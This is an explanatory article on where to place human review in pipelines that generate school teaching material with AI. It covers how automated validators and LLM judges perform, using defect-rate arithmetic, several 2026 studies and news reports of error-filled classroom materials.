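# Human review of AI-generated educational content: where to place it and how it interacts with automated validation

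## What is a content pipeline, and what do validators and reviewers do in it?

A content pipeline is the series of steps that turns a request for teaching material into something a student reads or answers. Long before they had computers, publishers and test makers used pipelines in which a writer drafted the material, an editor marked up the draft, and someone worked through the answer key. In the past few years, large language models, which are programs that write text in response to instructions, have become able to draft a hundred quiz questions in less time than a person needs to check ten. So schools and companies now use software to check the drafts as well, and ask people to look at some or all of what remains.

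An *item* is one unit of content that somebody accepts or rejects as a whole, such as a question with its answer, an exercise or a lesson. The *generator* is the language model that drafts items, together with its prompts and source material. A *validator* is any automated check that passes or rejects an item. It can be a simple test that a question has four options, or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model instructed to assess the item against written criteria. A *reviewer* is a person who passes or rejects items. A *defect* is a fault that should keep an item from reaching learners, and an *escape* is a defective item that passes every check and reaches them.

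In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave students a printed agenda, a planner with some reference pages, that contained obvious errors. Its map of the United States labeled Kentucky "Venecky", Louisiana "Lookoong" and Alabama "Alotome". The local television station WDRB (2026) reported that the booklet also had a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. A student noticed the map within a day. Administrators then warned teachers about mistakes on pages 19 through 36 and told them to have students tear those pages out.

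Records WDRB later obtained show that the school designed the agenda itself and the district printed it, for a little over $3,000. Only two other schools in the district printed their own; the rest used an outside vendor. WDRB called the errors "seemingly AI-generated", but the district has not confirmed that AI produced the faulty pages. Its spokesperson, Barnard Baker, called the episode an isolated incident and said staff should verify material before sharing it, whether it comes from AI tools, published sources or anywhere else. Baker did not say who made the pages or whether anyone had read them before they went to print.

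Parents had reason to suspect AI. At a teacher training in Charleston, South Carolina, that Fortune (2026) described the same month, an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world and got one that labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The resemblance doesn't establish where the Louisville map came from, but its origin matters less here than how it got into the agenda. Almost any adult who looked at that map would have rejected it. Baker also said that the agenda was not part of the district's "instructional materials process", which suggests that the district didn't apply its curriculum checks, whatever they are, to these pages.

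### One question, step by step

Suppose a publisher wants a sixth-grade question on dividing fractions. In the first step, *specification*, an editor uses the curriculum and what the publisher knows about the students to write instructions for the next step. The instructions require a word problem that divides one fraction by another and has a whole-number answer, four options with exactly one correct, a worked solution, and sentences that an eleven-year-old can read. If the editor leaves out the reading level, later checks have no standard for it.

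In the *generation* stage, an AI model writes a draft from the specification, often with sample questions or a textbook page as well. Suppose the draft reads: "A jug holds 3/4 of a liter of juice. How many 1/8-liter glasses can you fill?" The options are 6, 3/32, 7/8 and 8, and the answer key wrongly marks 3/32, the result of multiplying the fractions instead of dividing them.

*Automated validation* takes the draft and the specification and returns a verdict, preferably with a reason. A format test finds four options and one marked answer, so it passes the item. A short program then divides 3/4 by 1/8, gets 6, and rejects the item because the answer key gives a different value. An LLM judge might also rate the wording and the worked solution. If the publisher requires the item to pass every test, one failure is enough to reject it.

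The rejected draft and the reason for its rejection go to *repair*, which produces a new draft, unless the publisher decides that discarding the item is cheaper. The generator usually makes the repair, and here it changes the key to 6. The new draft must go through validation again from the beginning, because a model told that the key is wrong may also rewrite the numbers or the solution and break something that was correct. This time the item passes and becomes an *approved item*, which means any item the validator has passed, whether or not a person has seen it.

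In *human review*, a person reads the approved item, perhaps with the validator's verdict displayed beside it, and decides whether to accept, edit or reject it. A careful reviewer may stop at the word "holds", because 3/4 of a liter could be either the amount of juice in the jug or the size of the jug. Most students will guess right, but a literal-minded one could lose time over it. The arithmetic program could not catch this because it worked only on the two numbers. The reviewer changes "holds" to "contains" and accepts the item.

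*Release* puts accepted items into a book, a test or an app. Withdrawing a bad item is easy before this step and awkward after it, as the torn-out pages at Farnsley show. In *use*, the last step, students work through the item and produce feedback, such as complaints or a suspicious pattern of the strongest students all choosing an option that the key marks wrong. The check that worked at Farnsley came from a child at this step.

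Many real pipelines are shorter. *What K–12 Educators Are Actually Prompting to AI* (Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 150,000 prompts that about 4,400 teachers wrote on one educational platform in October 2024. Creating teaching materials was among the most common tasks, and most teachers relied on a single AI assistant rather than specialized tools. For a teacher working this way, the prompt is the specification, there is probably no separate validator, and human review is whatever checking the teacher has time to do before class.

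Other pipelines have no reviewer. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a market survey by a nonprofit that reviews school curricula, separates tools for teachers from tools for students. With a lesson planner, the teacher ought to be the last check before the material reaches the class. When a tutoring program writes a practice problem while the student waits, no one reviews it, so only a validator could stop a bad problem.

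### The four outcomes of a check

Any check on an item, by software or by a person, can end in four ways. It can catch a defect, miss a defect, pass a sound item or reject a sound item. Imagine that a generator drafts 1,000 items, that 100 of them are defective, and that a validator sorts them like this:

| | Validator rejects | Validator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
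| Sound items | 45 (wrongly rejected) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The validator's *catch rate* is the share of defective items it rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. A *false rejection* is a sound item it rejects, and here there are 45, or 5% of the sound items. The *residual defect rate* is the share of approved items that are defective, here 20 of 875, or about 2.3%. If the publisher releases all the approved items without human review, those 20 become escapes.

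People mix up the catch rate and the residual defect rate fairly often, and the two can move separately. Write *d* for the share of drafts that are defective, *c* for the validator's catch rate and *f* for the share of sound items it wrongly rejects. Then

residual defect rate = *d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The residual defect rate is the number of defective items approved divided by the number of all items approved. If the same validator checks the output of a worse generator, one that gets 300 items in 1,000 wrong, it still catches 80% of the defects but misses 60 instead of 20. It approves 725 items, so the residual defect rate rises to about 8.3%. A publisher therefore can't work out the residual defect rate from the validator's catch rate alone.

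A single accuracy figure is even less useful. The validator in the table gives the right verdict on 935 of 1,000 items, or 93.5%, but a validator that passed every item would score 90%.

False rejections do some harm even though learners never see them. In the table, 45 of the 125 rejected items, more than a third, had nothing wrong with them. The publisher either throws these items away or sends them to a repair step that may well make them worse.

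The same counts apply to a reviewer, who starts with the 875 approved items and their 20 defects. If the reviewer catches half of those defects, 10 escape. The reviewer's catch rate is then 50% and the validator's is 80%, but the two rates are measured on different sets of items. The reviewer never sees the 80 defects the validator removed, which were quite possibly the easy ones.

### Kinds of defect

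A total count of defects doesn't show what kinds they are. The fractions question could go wrong in at least seven ways, and these need different checks.

A *wrong answer* is the most obvious error. For example, the key marks 3/32 as correct. An *invalid or ambiguous problem* has no answer, or more than one. The question might omit the amount of juice, or offer both 6 and 12/2 as options. Software can often detect both kinds of error in arithmetic, but ambiguity in a word like "holds" is harder to catch.

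Some items are correct but wrong for the class. A *wrong-level* item is too hard or too easy for the students. *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes tools that rewrite articles to different reading levels or generate "decodable" passages, in which children practice the letter-sound connections they are learning in phonics. Even a good story is defective as a decodable passage if it is full of spellings the class hasn't reached. An item can also be *off-curriculum*. EdReports points out that a generated passage or practice problem can be well made and still fall outside the standards, pacing or design of the program around it. Neither a human nor an automated checker can detect these faults without information about the course.

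A *poor explanation* reaches the right answer but teaches badly. "Flip the second fraction and multiply" gives 6 but doesn't show the student why the method works. *Bias* covers stereotyped or unfair content, and it can be invisible in a single item. One word problem about a girl baking is fine, but fifty in which only girls bake form a pattern, and someone has to read the set to find it. *Formatting* defects can change the question, as when the bar drops out of 3/4 and the page shows 34.

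Real complaints tend to involve several kinds of fault at once. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find 'Misinformation' in School Classwork* (September 2026) described classwork in the Houston school district with misspelled or invented places on a map, an odd-looking illustration of animals, and characters whose names changed within the same story. The radio station relied on a report it did not name and included no response from the district, so this is weak evidence of how common such faults are. Each sentence of a story with changing names could pass a spelling and grammar check, and only a person or program that compared paragraphs would catch the fault. Jean Burk, an author of test-preparation books whom KTRH interviewed, advised teachers to ask the AI tool to audit its own draft a second or third time. This adds a validator, but one that may miss the same kinds of errors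 that the generator makes.

The news site Chalkbeat found an alphabet without an F on Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for classroom materials. Other defects lie outside the text. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that when errors came to light in Texas's state-produced curriculum, State Board of Education member Pérez-Díaz was particularly alarmed by the licensing errors. Pérez-Díaz noted that publishers in Texas sign affidavits that their authors have checked for errors. These affidavits record that a check took place, but not what share of the errors it caught.

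A wrong answer key with a fluent explanation is probably more harmful than an embarrassing defect like "Venecky." Students at Farnsley are unlikely to believe Venecky is real, but the answer key doesn't look absurd, and a student who trusts it learns the mistake.

### The scale of use and the state of the evidence

Teachers took up these tools quickly. In RAND surveys cited by EdReports, the share of teachers using AI for instructional planning rose from roughly a quarter in the 2023–24 school year to more than half in 2024–25. The rise seems to have slowed since. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that educators' use had held steady over the past year. When Ipsos (2026) asked teachers how many days in a school week they used AI for lesson planning or other preparation, 44% answered none, 22% one day and 8% all five. These surveys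 count teachers rather than generated items, so they provide little evidence of how much generated material students see.

The companies offer little evidence for their AI tools. EdReports looked at the public materials of ten providers (four large publishers, three mid-sized curriculum companies and three digital-first firms). Only one cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool. Several presented research on an older product, usually from before the AI feature existed. All ten gave some version of the "human-in-the-loop" assurance that AI supports teachers and does not replace them. Some had built checks into the product to support this claim, but EdReports could not tell whether all had.

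The brief shows that a school district would struggle to find out whether the AI features are bad. It can't show that they are, because it rated no products and covered only ten companies, which EdReports picked by hand. In *Study*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, Apfel quoted EdReports' chief academic officer, Courtney Allison, on the lack of evidence: "I was surprised at how little there was." Apfel also spoke to Matt Moyer, an elementary school principal in Pennsylvania, who had discovered that some tools his school already used had built-in AI that nobody had mentioned. A district can review a product carefully at purchase and still find an AI generator in it a year later.

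Outside reviewers have not filled the gap. Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 educational products for their learning potential, paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on AI safety risks, according to EdReports. Learning Commons offers validators, which it calls evaluators, that automatically score a model's output against rubrics from learning science. It built them for developers to use while making a product, so they give little direct help to a district comparing finished products.

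That leaves much of the checking to whoever runs the pipeline, and human review takes time. In a Gallup survey that EdReports cites, teachers who use AI weekly reported saving an average of nearly six hours a week, and carefully reviewing everything the tools produce would use up some of that time. A validator is practical to run on every item, but it misses some defects and rejects some sound work. The obvious solution is to use both and have people catch what the software misses.

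Reviewers can be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without enough checking and so miss its errors. A reviewer who sees that an item has passed automated validation may read it less closely than they would without seeing the verdict.

In the earlier example, the reviewer caught half of the 20 defective items that the validator missed, so 10 escaped. This holds only if seeing the word "passed" on the screen doesn't affect the reviewer's catch rate. If it lowers that rate from 50% to 20%, 16 of the 20 escape.

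## How accurate are automated validators of educational content?

The 80% catch rate in the example of 1,000 drafts was an assumption. Measuring a real catch rate requires a set of drafts whose defects are already known, including drafts that the validator rejected. Studies of generated teaching material rarely have such a set. In most of them, experts judge the final material, which gives the residual defect rate but doesn't show how many defects the validator caught.

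Validators also differ in what they check items against. A format test checks them against a template, a solver against its own answer, a source check against a quoted passage, an LLM judge against written criteria, and a trained classifier against a record of past decisions. A validator can't detect a fault that its standard doesn't cover.

### Format and reference checks

Ordinary programs can count a question's answer options, confirm that the answer key matches one of them, compile the formulas and look up every cross-reference. These checks are close to perfect on the narrow faults they cover. In *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) ran automated checks on AI-drafted training chapters for professionals and found no invalid references among the 268 they looked up.

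The chapters did worse on teaching in the same set of checks, with only five of ten reaching the 70% mark for "pedagogical progression". They scored 95% for accuracy, but on a sample of only 20 examples. The team planned an expert sign-off but has incomplete records of it, so it is hard to know whether a teacher would agree with either score.

### Solving the problem again

In the fractions example, a short program solved the problem and compared its answer with the key. Twelfth-grade calculus problems with written solutions are harder to check this way, so developers use a language model. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Vietnam's Grade 12 mathematics curriculum.

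Each run starts from a requirement that specifies a question format, a learning outcome and a level (recognition, comprehension or application). The system picks a few questions with the same format and a matching level from a bank of 4,555 exam questions that teachers had labeled, and uses them as examples of style and difficulty. The generator drafts a question and revises it once. Then a *verifier*, a language model prompted to act as a strict mathematics teacher, solves the question, checks the official answer and solution, and checks that the question meets the requirement.

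The system accepts an item only after three passes in a row. A failure resets the count to zero and sends the draft back for a rewrite, along with the verifier's reasons. The system allows at most three rewrites before it gives up on the requirement.

One short-answer item needed all three rewrites. The draft asked where the tangent to a transformed cubic curve has slope −3 and gave the answer as 2, but the verifier calculated ±3√6. The first rewrite changed the curve and gave 0.5, but the verifier calculated ±4. The second changed the answer to −4, which the verifier rejected because 4 is also a solution. The third added the condition that *x* is negative, and the item then passed three times in a row. The verifier had caught two wrong answers and a missing condition. The first rewrite also shows how a repair can introduce a new error, since the generator replaced the curve as well as the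 answer and then made a mistake about the new curve.

The team ran 50 requirements through the system twice, once with Qwen3-8B and once with gpt-oss-20b, both fairly small open models. In each run, the same model wrote, verified and repaired the drafts, under different prompts. Each run produced an accepted draft for 47 of the 50 requirements (94%).

Mathematics teachers then passed 56.8% of the 44 Qwen items they reviewed and 56.4% of the 39 gpt-oss items. They didn't know which model had written an item or the verifier's result for it.

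To pass, an item had to be mathematically correct, match the learning outcome, and score at least 4 out of 5 for both level and clarity. The teachers rated about 95% of the items as correct and about 95% as matching the outcome. Items fell short mostly on level, where the average scores were 3.83 and 3.64, and on clarity, where they were 4.10 and 3.69.

The reviewers also marked 32 error flags:

| Flag | Count |
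|---|---|
| Invalid problem statement | 14 |
| Formatting or formula error | 5 |
| Missing or incorrect solution step | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 2 |
| Wrong learning outcome | 2 |
| Too hard | 2 |
| Ambiguous or missing condition | 2 |
| Multiple valid answers | 1 |
| Too easy | 1 |

There were 14 flags for invalid statements, but only about five of the 83 items failed on correctness. Two reviewers may have flagged the same item in some cases, but the teachers probably also rated some items correct because the answer followed from the problem, even though they noticed something wrong with the problem itself. If so, "95% correct" overstates the quality of the items.

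The teachers also appear to have missed errors. One published example asks for the equation of a plane, and its options include 5*x* − 2*y* − 3*z* = 0, which the key marks as correct, and −5*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 0. The second equation is the first multiplied by −1, so both describe the same plane and the question has two right answers. Both reviewers rated it mathematically correct and failed it only for clarity. An example of unverified generator output in the same paper has the same flaw, with *e*² − 1 as one option and an unevaluated expression equal to it as another. A program that compared the options would catch this more reliably than a person reading them.

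### What the 94% and the 56% measure

The 94% is the share of requirements for which the system eventually found a draft that the verifier would pass. It doesn't measure the verifier's accuracy, since a verifier that passed everything would score 100%. The 56% is a share of the items that teachers reviewed. If the unreviewed items resembled the reviewed ones, the Qwen run gave the teachers about 27 usable questions for 50 requirements.

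Neither figure is the verifier's catch rate, which can't be calculated because no experts reviewed the drafts that the verifier rejected. If 90% of the generator's first drafts were unfit for class, a process that ended with 43% unfit helped a great deal, but if 45% were unfit to begin with, it did almost nothing. The published results are consistent with either case. Running the system without its verifier would have helped to distinguish the two, but Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

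The gpt-oss run needed only 0.34 repairs per accepted item, so at least two-thirds of its accepted items were never rejected by the verifier. Teachers failed more than 40% of the items they saw from that run, so the verifier must have passed quite a few of the failed items on its first check.

### Why repeated checks help less than they seem to

How much it helps to require three passes in a row depends on how correlated the checks are. Suppose a verifier misses 30% of defective items. If its three checks were independent, only 2.7% of defective items would pass all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If the checks were fully correlated, every defective item that passed the first would also pass the other two, and 30% would still get through.

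Repeated checks by the same model probably share some errors but not all. If the model can't recognize the fault in 200 of 1,000 defective items, and misses each of the other 800 one time in eight, a single check misses 200 + 100 = 300, or 30%. Three checks miss the 200 and about two of the rest, or 20%. Repetition catches nearly all the occasional misses, but no number of checks will catch the faults that the model can't recognize. Repetition also increases false rejections. If each independent check wrongly rejects 5% of sound items, three checks reject about 14%.

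In VeriMath, the same model writes and verifies each item, so a mistaken idea about mathematics is likely to affect both steps. The repair loop adds another risk, because the generator keeps rewriting a draft until it passes, and a draft can pass with a fault that the verifier can't detect.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark physics answers: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Marking answers differs from vetting questions, so applying the results to validators is an extrapolation, but both tasks require a model to judge whether the physics is correct. The set included 1,151 school and textbook questions with answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5. Three people marked the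 same answers.

On 13 of these answers, all five models gave full marks and the human mark was zero. One of the 13 answered a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. It counted the weight of the water but left out the air pressing down on it, which made the force too small by a factor of almost seven.

Chance is unlikely to explain that many shared mistakes. The humans gave less than full marks to 499 of the 1,151 answers. For five independent markers to make the same 13 mistakes among those 499, each would typically have to give full marks to nearly half of the 499. That is hard to reconcile with the models' average errors on this set, which ranged from 9% to 19% of the available marks. The models seem to have shared some wrong assumptions.

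Averaging the five marks didn't solve the problem. On a separate set of 771 university exam questions, the average was off by 21.6% of the available marks, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone was off by 20.2%. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, found a similar overlap when models answer questions: GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got much the same ones right and wrong across its 480 questions, with a correlation of 0.94. A verifier that solves a problem again is also answering a question, so this overlap probably carries over to checking.

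### Checking against a source or an answer key

The human markers in the physics study had an advantage over the models because they could see the official answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave it to the models as well, the 13 unanimous mistakes of that kind fell to two, and the error in the average of the five marks fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks.

They also gave the models a false solution, made by, for example, flipping a sign or changing the answer by a factor of ten. The error rose to 31.6%, far higher than with no solution. In five cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked fully correct.

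This matters for validators because the generator's answer key is also a reference, and it may be wrong. VeriMath's verifier receives the official answer and solution along with the problem, which may bias a model toward agreeing with the key instead of testing it. It seems safer to hide the key, have the verifier solve the problem, and let a program compare the two answers, though neither study tested this on generated questions.

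Even a correct answer key can cause false rejections. All five models gave a score of zero to nine answers that deserved full marks when they didn't have the key, and to 12 when they did. The models tended to reject answers that were right but rounded or worded differently, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4.

An answer key exists only if someone has already solved the problem. Without one, a validator can check a factual question against the passage it came from. Krishnan and colleagues built their benchmark this way. Their system writes a multiple-choice question from one to three sentences by a regulator or professional body, such as a workplace limit on anesthetic gas. A model then checks that the quotation fully supports the answer. The system also checks for a second correct option, two options that paraphrase each other, and questions so easy that three smaller models can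 all answer them unaided.

Two people also rated a sample of the questions by hand, and their "good" labels matched the automated ones about 67% of the time. That agreement is low, and it may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if two-thirds of the questions were good, a filter that passed everything would agree with the raters just as often. The pipeline also takes a shortcut with repairs by returning a rewritten question to the check it failed, apparently without repeating the earlier ones.

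A source check can show that an answer follows from a passage, but not that the passage is up to date or that the fact is worth teaching.

### Judges and panels

When content can't be checked against an answer key or passage, developers usually use an LLM judge. The app company Campus AI uses a panel of them to filter the practice exercises that its system generates from students' documents. The company's own study, *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), reports that the panel rejects about 36% of candidate exercises.

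Eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses in American high schools) then rated 446 exercises that had passed the filter. They rated 86.5% as good, 5.6% as confusing, 3.6% as having more than one valid answer, 2.2% as factually incorrect and 2.0% as irrelevant. In their comments, they asked for more appropriate difficulty and more emphasis on concepts over details. The results are encouraging, but most exercises had only one rater, and teachers agreed only moderately on the 37 that two of them rated.

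Again, nobody reports having reviewed the rejects. Of every 1,000 candidates, the panel passes 640, and if the 446 exercises are typical, the teachers would find fault with about 86 of those. The panel therefore catches at most about 81% of defective candidates, and that would require all 360 rejects to be defective. But if the generator's defect rate were 13.5%, a panel that rejected 36% of candidates at random would leave the same 13.5% among the survivors. The data are consistent with either a good panel or a useless one, although a useless one seems unlikely.

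*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges more directly on a related task, evaluating the feedback that AI tutors write on students' assignments. Three researchers labeled 200 pieces of feedback on computer science work against 16 criteria. The team then measured agreement between the judges' labels and the researchers' labels with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

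The four prompted judges had kappas between −0.02 and 0.08 on content quality, which covers things like whether feedback is specific, clear and tied to the assignment's goals. They matched the researchers' labels around 60% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. Putting labeled examples in the prompt made no real difference. Training one of the models, GPT-4.1, on 100 labeled cases raised its kappa to 0.32. The human coders averaged 0.49 with one another on a small calibration set.

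The judges were better at spotting hallucinations, meaning feedback that contradicted the student's work, itself or known facts. The best prompted judge, o3-pro, agreed with the labels 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, compared with 90% and 0.70 for the human coders. The judge's scores may be too high, because the researchers could consult hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while making their own.

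The trained GPT-4.1 had the best agreement overall, but o3-pro did better on hallucinations. A team that picked its judge by the overall score would have chosen the one worse at catching false statements. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a team would need some labeled examples of its own to find out.

### Classifiers trained on past rejections

Test makers, unusually, have years of records of which questions they kept and which they rejected. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, used 52,759 mathematics and English items from a large American testing program, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. They trained a classifier on the text of each item and a short critique of it by a very small language model, then tested the classifier on items not used in training.

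Because this test includes rejected items, it gives an actual catch rate. The classifier produces a probability of rejection, and the user chooses how high that must be before the item fails. The last column below follows from the published rates and the share of items that the program rejected in each subject:

| Subject and threshold | Catch rate | Sound items wrongly rejected | Residual defect rate |
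|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.5 | 77% | 21% | about 16% |
| Mathematics, 0.25 | 91% | 44% | about 9% |
| English, 0.5 | 49% | 17% | about 21% |
| English, 0.25 | 88% | 69% | about 14% |

Lowering the threshold catches far more defects, but in English it rejects more than two-thirds of the sound items and still leaves about one in seven approved items defective. Maeda and Lu suggest that this can be a reasonable tradeoff when items are cheap to generate.

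When the researchers simply asked the small language model to accept or reject items, it rejected 17% of the bad ones and 17% of the good ones, so its verdicts were useless. Its critiques apparently still contained useful information, because they improved the trained classifier for nearly every kind of rejection.

The classifier's worst result on item content was for bias, sensitivity, fairness and accessibility, where it caught only 27% of the items that the program had rejected for those reasons, nearly all of them in English. That estimate rests on limited records, since only 19% of the rejected test items had usable reasons. The low rate may partly reflect the classifier's input, which left out the reading passages and pictures, where an offensive or unfair detail could easily be. The input also left out the answer keys, so the classifier could not detect a wrong one.

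These results come from an established item bank, and a language model may make different mistakes from the ones in the records. The rejected items also include some that the program dropped for problems such as corrupted data, which no reader of the text could detect, so the classifier is probably somewhat better on visible faults than the overall rates suggest.

### Which defects get through

The same model can validate one kind of material well and another poorly. In the physics study, the models ranked answers to the school and textbook questions roughly as the human markers did, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.85 even without the official solutions. The three models that could read images did slightly better still on scientific plots. On short essays, the correlations were close to zero.

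The essay result isn't entirely due to the models, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another either (their average correlation was 0.05). When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models marked sample essays, the models' average error fell from about 13 marks out of 100 to about 3, but their ranking of the essays didn't improve. They had learned roughly what mark an essay usually gets. An LLM judge that scores lesson explanations could do the same, and its scores would look accurate to anyone who checked only the average error.

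Sorted by kind of defect, the evidence looks like this:

| Defect | Most suitable validator | How well it seems to work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Solving again, with a trusted key if there is one | Well: two flags in 83 VeriMath items and 2.2% of the Advanced Placement exercises |
| Invalid or ambiguous problem | Solving again, plus a program that compares the options | Unevenly: the most common flag in VeriMath |
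| Off-curriculum | LLM judge that has the learning outcomes | Fairly well in the two studies that report it |
| Wrong level | LLM judge with examples from the same exam | Poorly: average level scores fell short of the pass mark |
| Poor explanation | LLM judge trained on local examples | Poorly: near chance without training, in tutor feedback |
| Bias | Trained classifier, so far | Poorly: 27% caught |
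| Formatting | Ordinary program | Very well on broken references, less well on how formulas look |

Few wrong answers survive in the pipelines in the first row, but a capable generator may not make many to begin with, and the ones that pass the validator are likely to be those that look correct. The swimming pool answer, for example, had sensible units and a plausible method, and a reviewer without the official solution could easily have accepted it too.

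The weak rows mostly involve knowledge that isn't in the item. Whether a question is too hard depends on the class, and whether an explanation suits the course depends on what the teacher has already covered. In VeriMath, one reviewer objected that the solution to the plane question used vectors in a way that high schools don't teach. A verifier that solves the problem again would not detect this problem, because the mathematics is right.

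## Where in the pipeline can human review be placed?

Human reviewers can supply knowledge of courses and classes that automated validators lack, but what they know depends on their role. A curriculum specialist knows what the course should cover, while a teacher knows the students who are about to read the item.

A publisher can have someone check the instructions before the generator writes anything. Once there are drafts, reviewers can read every approved item, only those flagged by a check, or a random sample. The teacher can make a last check before class, and after release the publisher can study complaints and students' answers.

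### Specifications and prompts, before generation

A reviewer placed before the main generation run reads the specification, the prompt and perhaps a few trial outputs. If the instructions leave out the reading level, one correction fixes the problem for every item that follows, whether there are a hundred or a hundred thousand.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review on a related task in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*. A Q-matrix is a table that shows which skills or misconceptions each test question can reveal. Experts usually fill it in by hand, which is slow, and they often disagree. The team had language models fill in the table for an existing 26-question test on heat and temperature. The models labeled questions but did not write them, so applying the result to generated lessons is an extrapolation.

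The first structured prompt gave the models a list of known misconceptions. The models overused the list, flagging a misconception about heat just because the word "temperature" appeared in the question. The second version added rules, such as that a misconception only counts if it could plausibly lead a student to a wrong answer. For the third, five physics education researchers with doctorates labeled the same five questions and wrote down their reasoning. The team discussed these answers, turned them into worked examples and added them to the prompt.

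Zhang and colleagues compared the tables by using each one to predict which questions students had answered correctly, with data from about 614 students. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With GPT-5's most confident labels, adding the experts' examples raised the AUC from 0.727 to 0.780. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.752. The test's original expert-made table scored 0.717.

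That looks like a good result for expert work on five questions, but on a second measure, the average size of the prediction error, the examples helped three of the six models and made the other three very slightly worse. The five questions also seem to come from the same test. If so, the models had been given expert answers for almost a fifth of the questions they went on to label. As the paper acknowledges, a table can also predict students' answers well without being right about why they made their mistakes.

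Reviewing the generator's instructions works best on errors that recur for the same reason. It can't prevent one-off errors, because a generator with flawless instructions can still mark the wrong answer to a fractions question as correct. A mistake in the instructions also does more damage than a mistake in one item. If a specialist sets the wrong reading level, every item will have it, and a validator that uses the same specification won't flag the error.

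### Every approved item, before release

Here the reviewer sees the complete item, much as a student will. A reviewer who knows the subject and the course can in principle catch any defect visible in a single item. The work grows in proportion to the number of items. In the earlier example, the validator approved 875 items, 20 of them defective, so a reviewer would have to read about 44 items for every defective one.

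Test makers accept that workload when scores matter a great deal. Universities use the Duolingo English Test, an online exam, to decide whether applicants know enough English. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) describes how Duolingo produced the test's reading tasks at the time. Specialists defined what academic reading involves and wrote specifications for the passages and questions. GPT-4 then generated the passages and questions in bulk, and software removed drafts with obvious problems, such as questions that were far too long or had little to do with the passage.

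People then reviewed the content twice. In the item quality review, they checked that a passage was the right type of text and that the questions tested the intended reading skills. In the fairness and bias review, they checked factual accuracy and looked for topics that might upset some test takers or disadvantage them because of their culture. A distressing passage can lower someone's score for reasons unrelated to their English. Duolingo trained the reviewers with its own materials and wrote quality guidelines for each type of task.

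A separate fairness review seems sensible, since bias was the content fault that Maeda and Lu's classifier caught least often. A reviewer who is checking whether an answer follows from the passage may not consider who would find the passage offensive. Burstein and colleagues, most of whom worked for Duolingo, show that a large testing program can organize review this way. But they don't say how many items the reviewers rejected or how many defects the reviewers missed, so their account doesn't show how well it works.

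Duolingo also used reviewers' findings to improve its prompts and filters. In *STAIR-AIG*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) built a review tool around that idea and tried it on generated critical-thinking questions for grades 7 and 8. The tool first calculates simple statistics, such as sentence length and reading level. An expert then rates the passage, the question and each answer option on a three-point scale, adds comments and can rewrite the text. Kim, Li and colleagues plan to use all of this to improve the prompts and train the generator, so that later batches need fewer corrections.

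In the trial, one expert reviewed 24 items and gave each an overall rating: two were unusable, 15 needed revision, and seven were ready or nearly ready. Four LLM judges rated the same items against the same criteria, and none gave any item the lowest overall rating. o3-mini gave the top rating to 21 items, while o1-mini gave it to only six.

The expert's comments are more informative than the scores. In one item the answer appeared word for word in the passage. Another used a definition that didn't match the published research, and some items came close to testing reading comprehension instead of critical thinking. Statistics on sentence length would not reveal any of these faults.

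But with only one expert, the study cannot show whether the stricter ratings were correct. Kim and colleagues also ran only one round of review, so they could not test whether the feedback improves the next batch. The review work per item should fall over time only if it does.

Reviewers who read items one at a time will also miss bias that shows only across a whole set, however carefully they read.

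### Only the items that a check has flagged

*Routing* means sending only some items to a person, based on a score, a flag or a disagreement between checks. It can save reviewers a lot of reading because they look only where something seems wrong. Their workload then grows with the number of items sent to them, which depends partly on where the team sets the threshold, a choice that depends on cost.

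AI Textbook Auditor searches school textbooks for errors. Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran it on a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook. Language models flag possible errors, another model discards the flags it classifies as false, and a person reviews the rest, with the passage, a suggested correction and an explanation shown for each. The errors in published textbooks may differ from those in AI-generated material, but the reviewer's job would be much the same.

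The system raised 56 technical issues. An expert agreed with 35 of them (62.5%), called 13 debatable and rejected eight. One confirmed error was in an example search program that reported finding the value whether or not it was there. The expert confirmed all 18 flags about programming syntax, but only eight of the 18 about contradictions in the text.

Checking 56 short passages is far less work for a reviewer than reading 283 pages, and 35 of the passages (62.5%) led to a real error. But nobody has measured what share of the book's errors the system finds. Those 35 would be most of the technical errors if the book contains 40, but fewer than one in ten if it contains 400.

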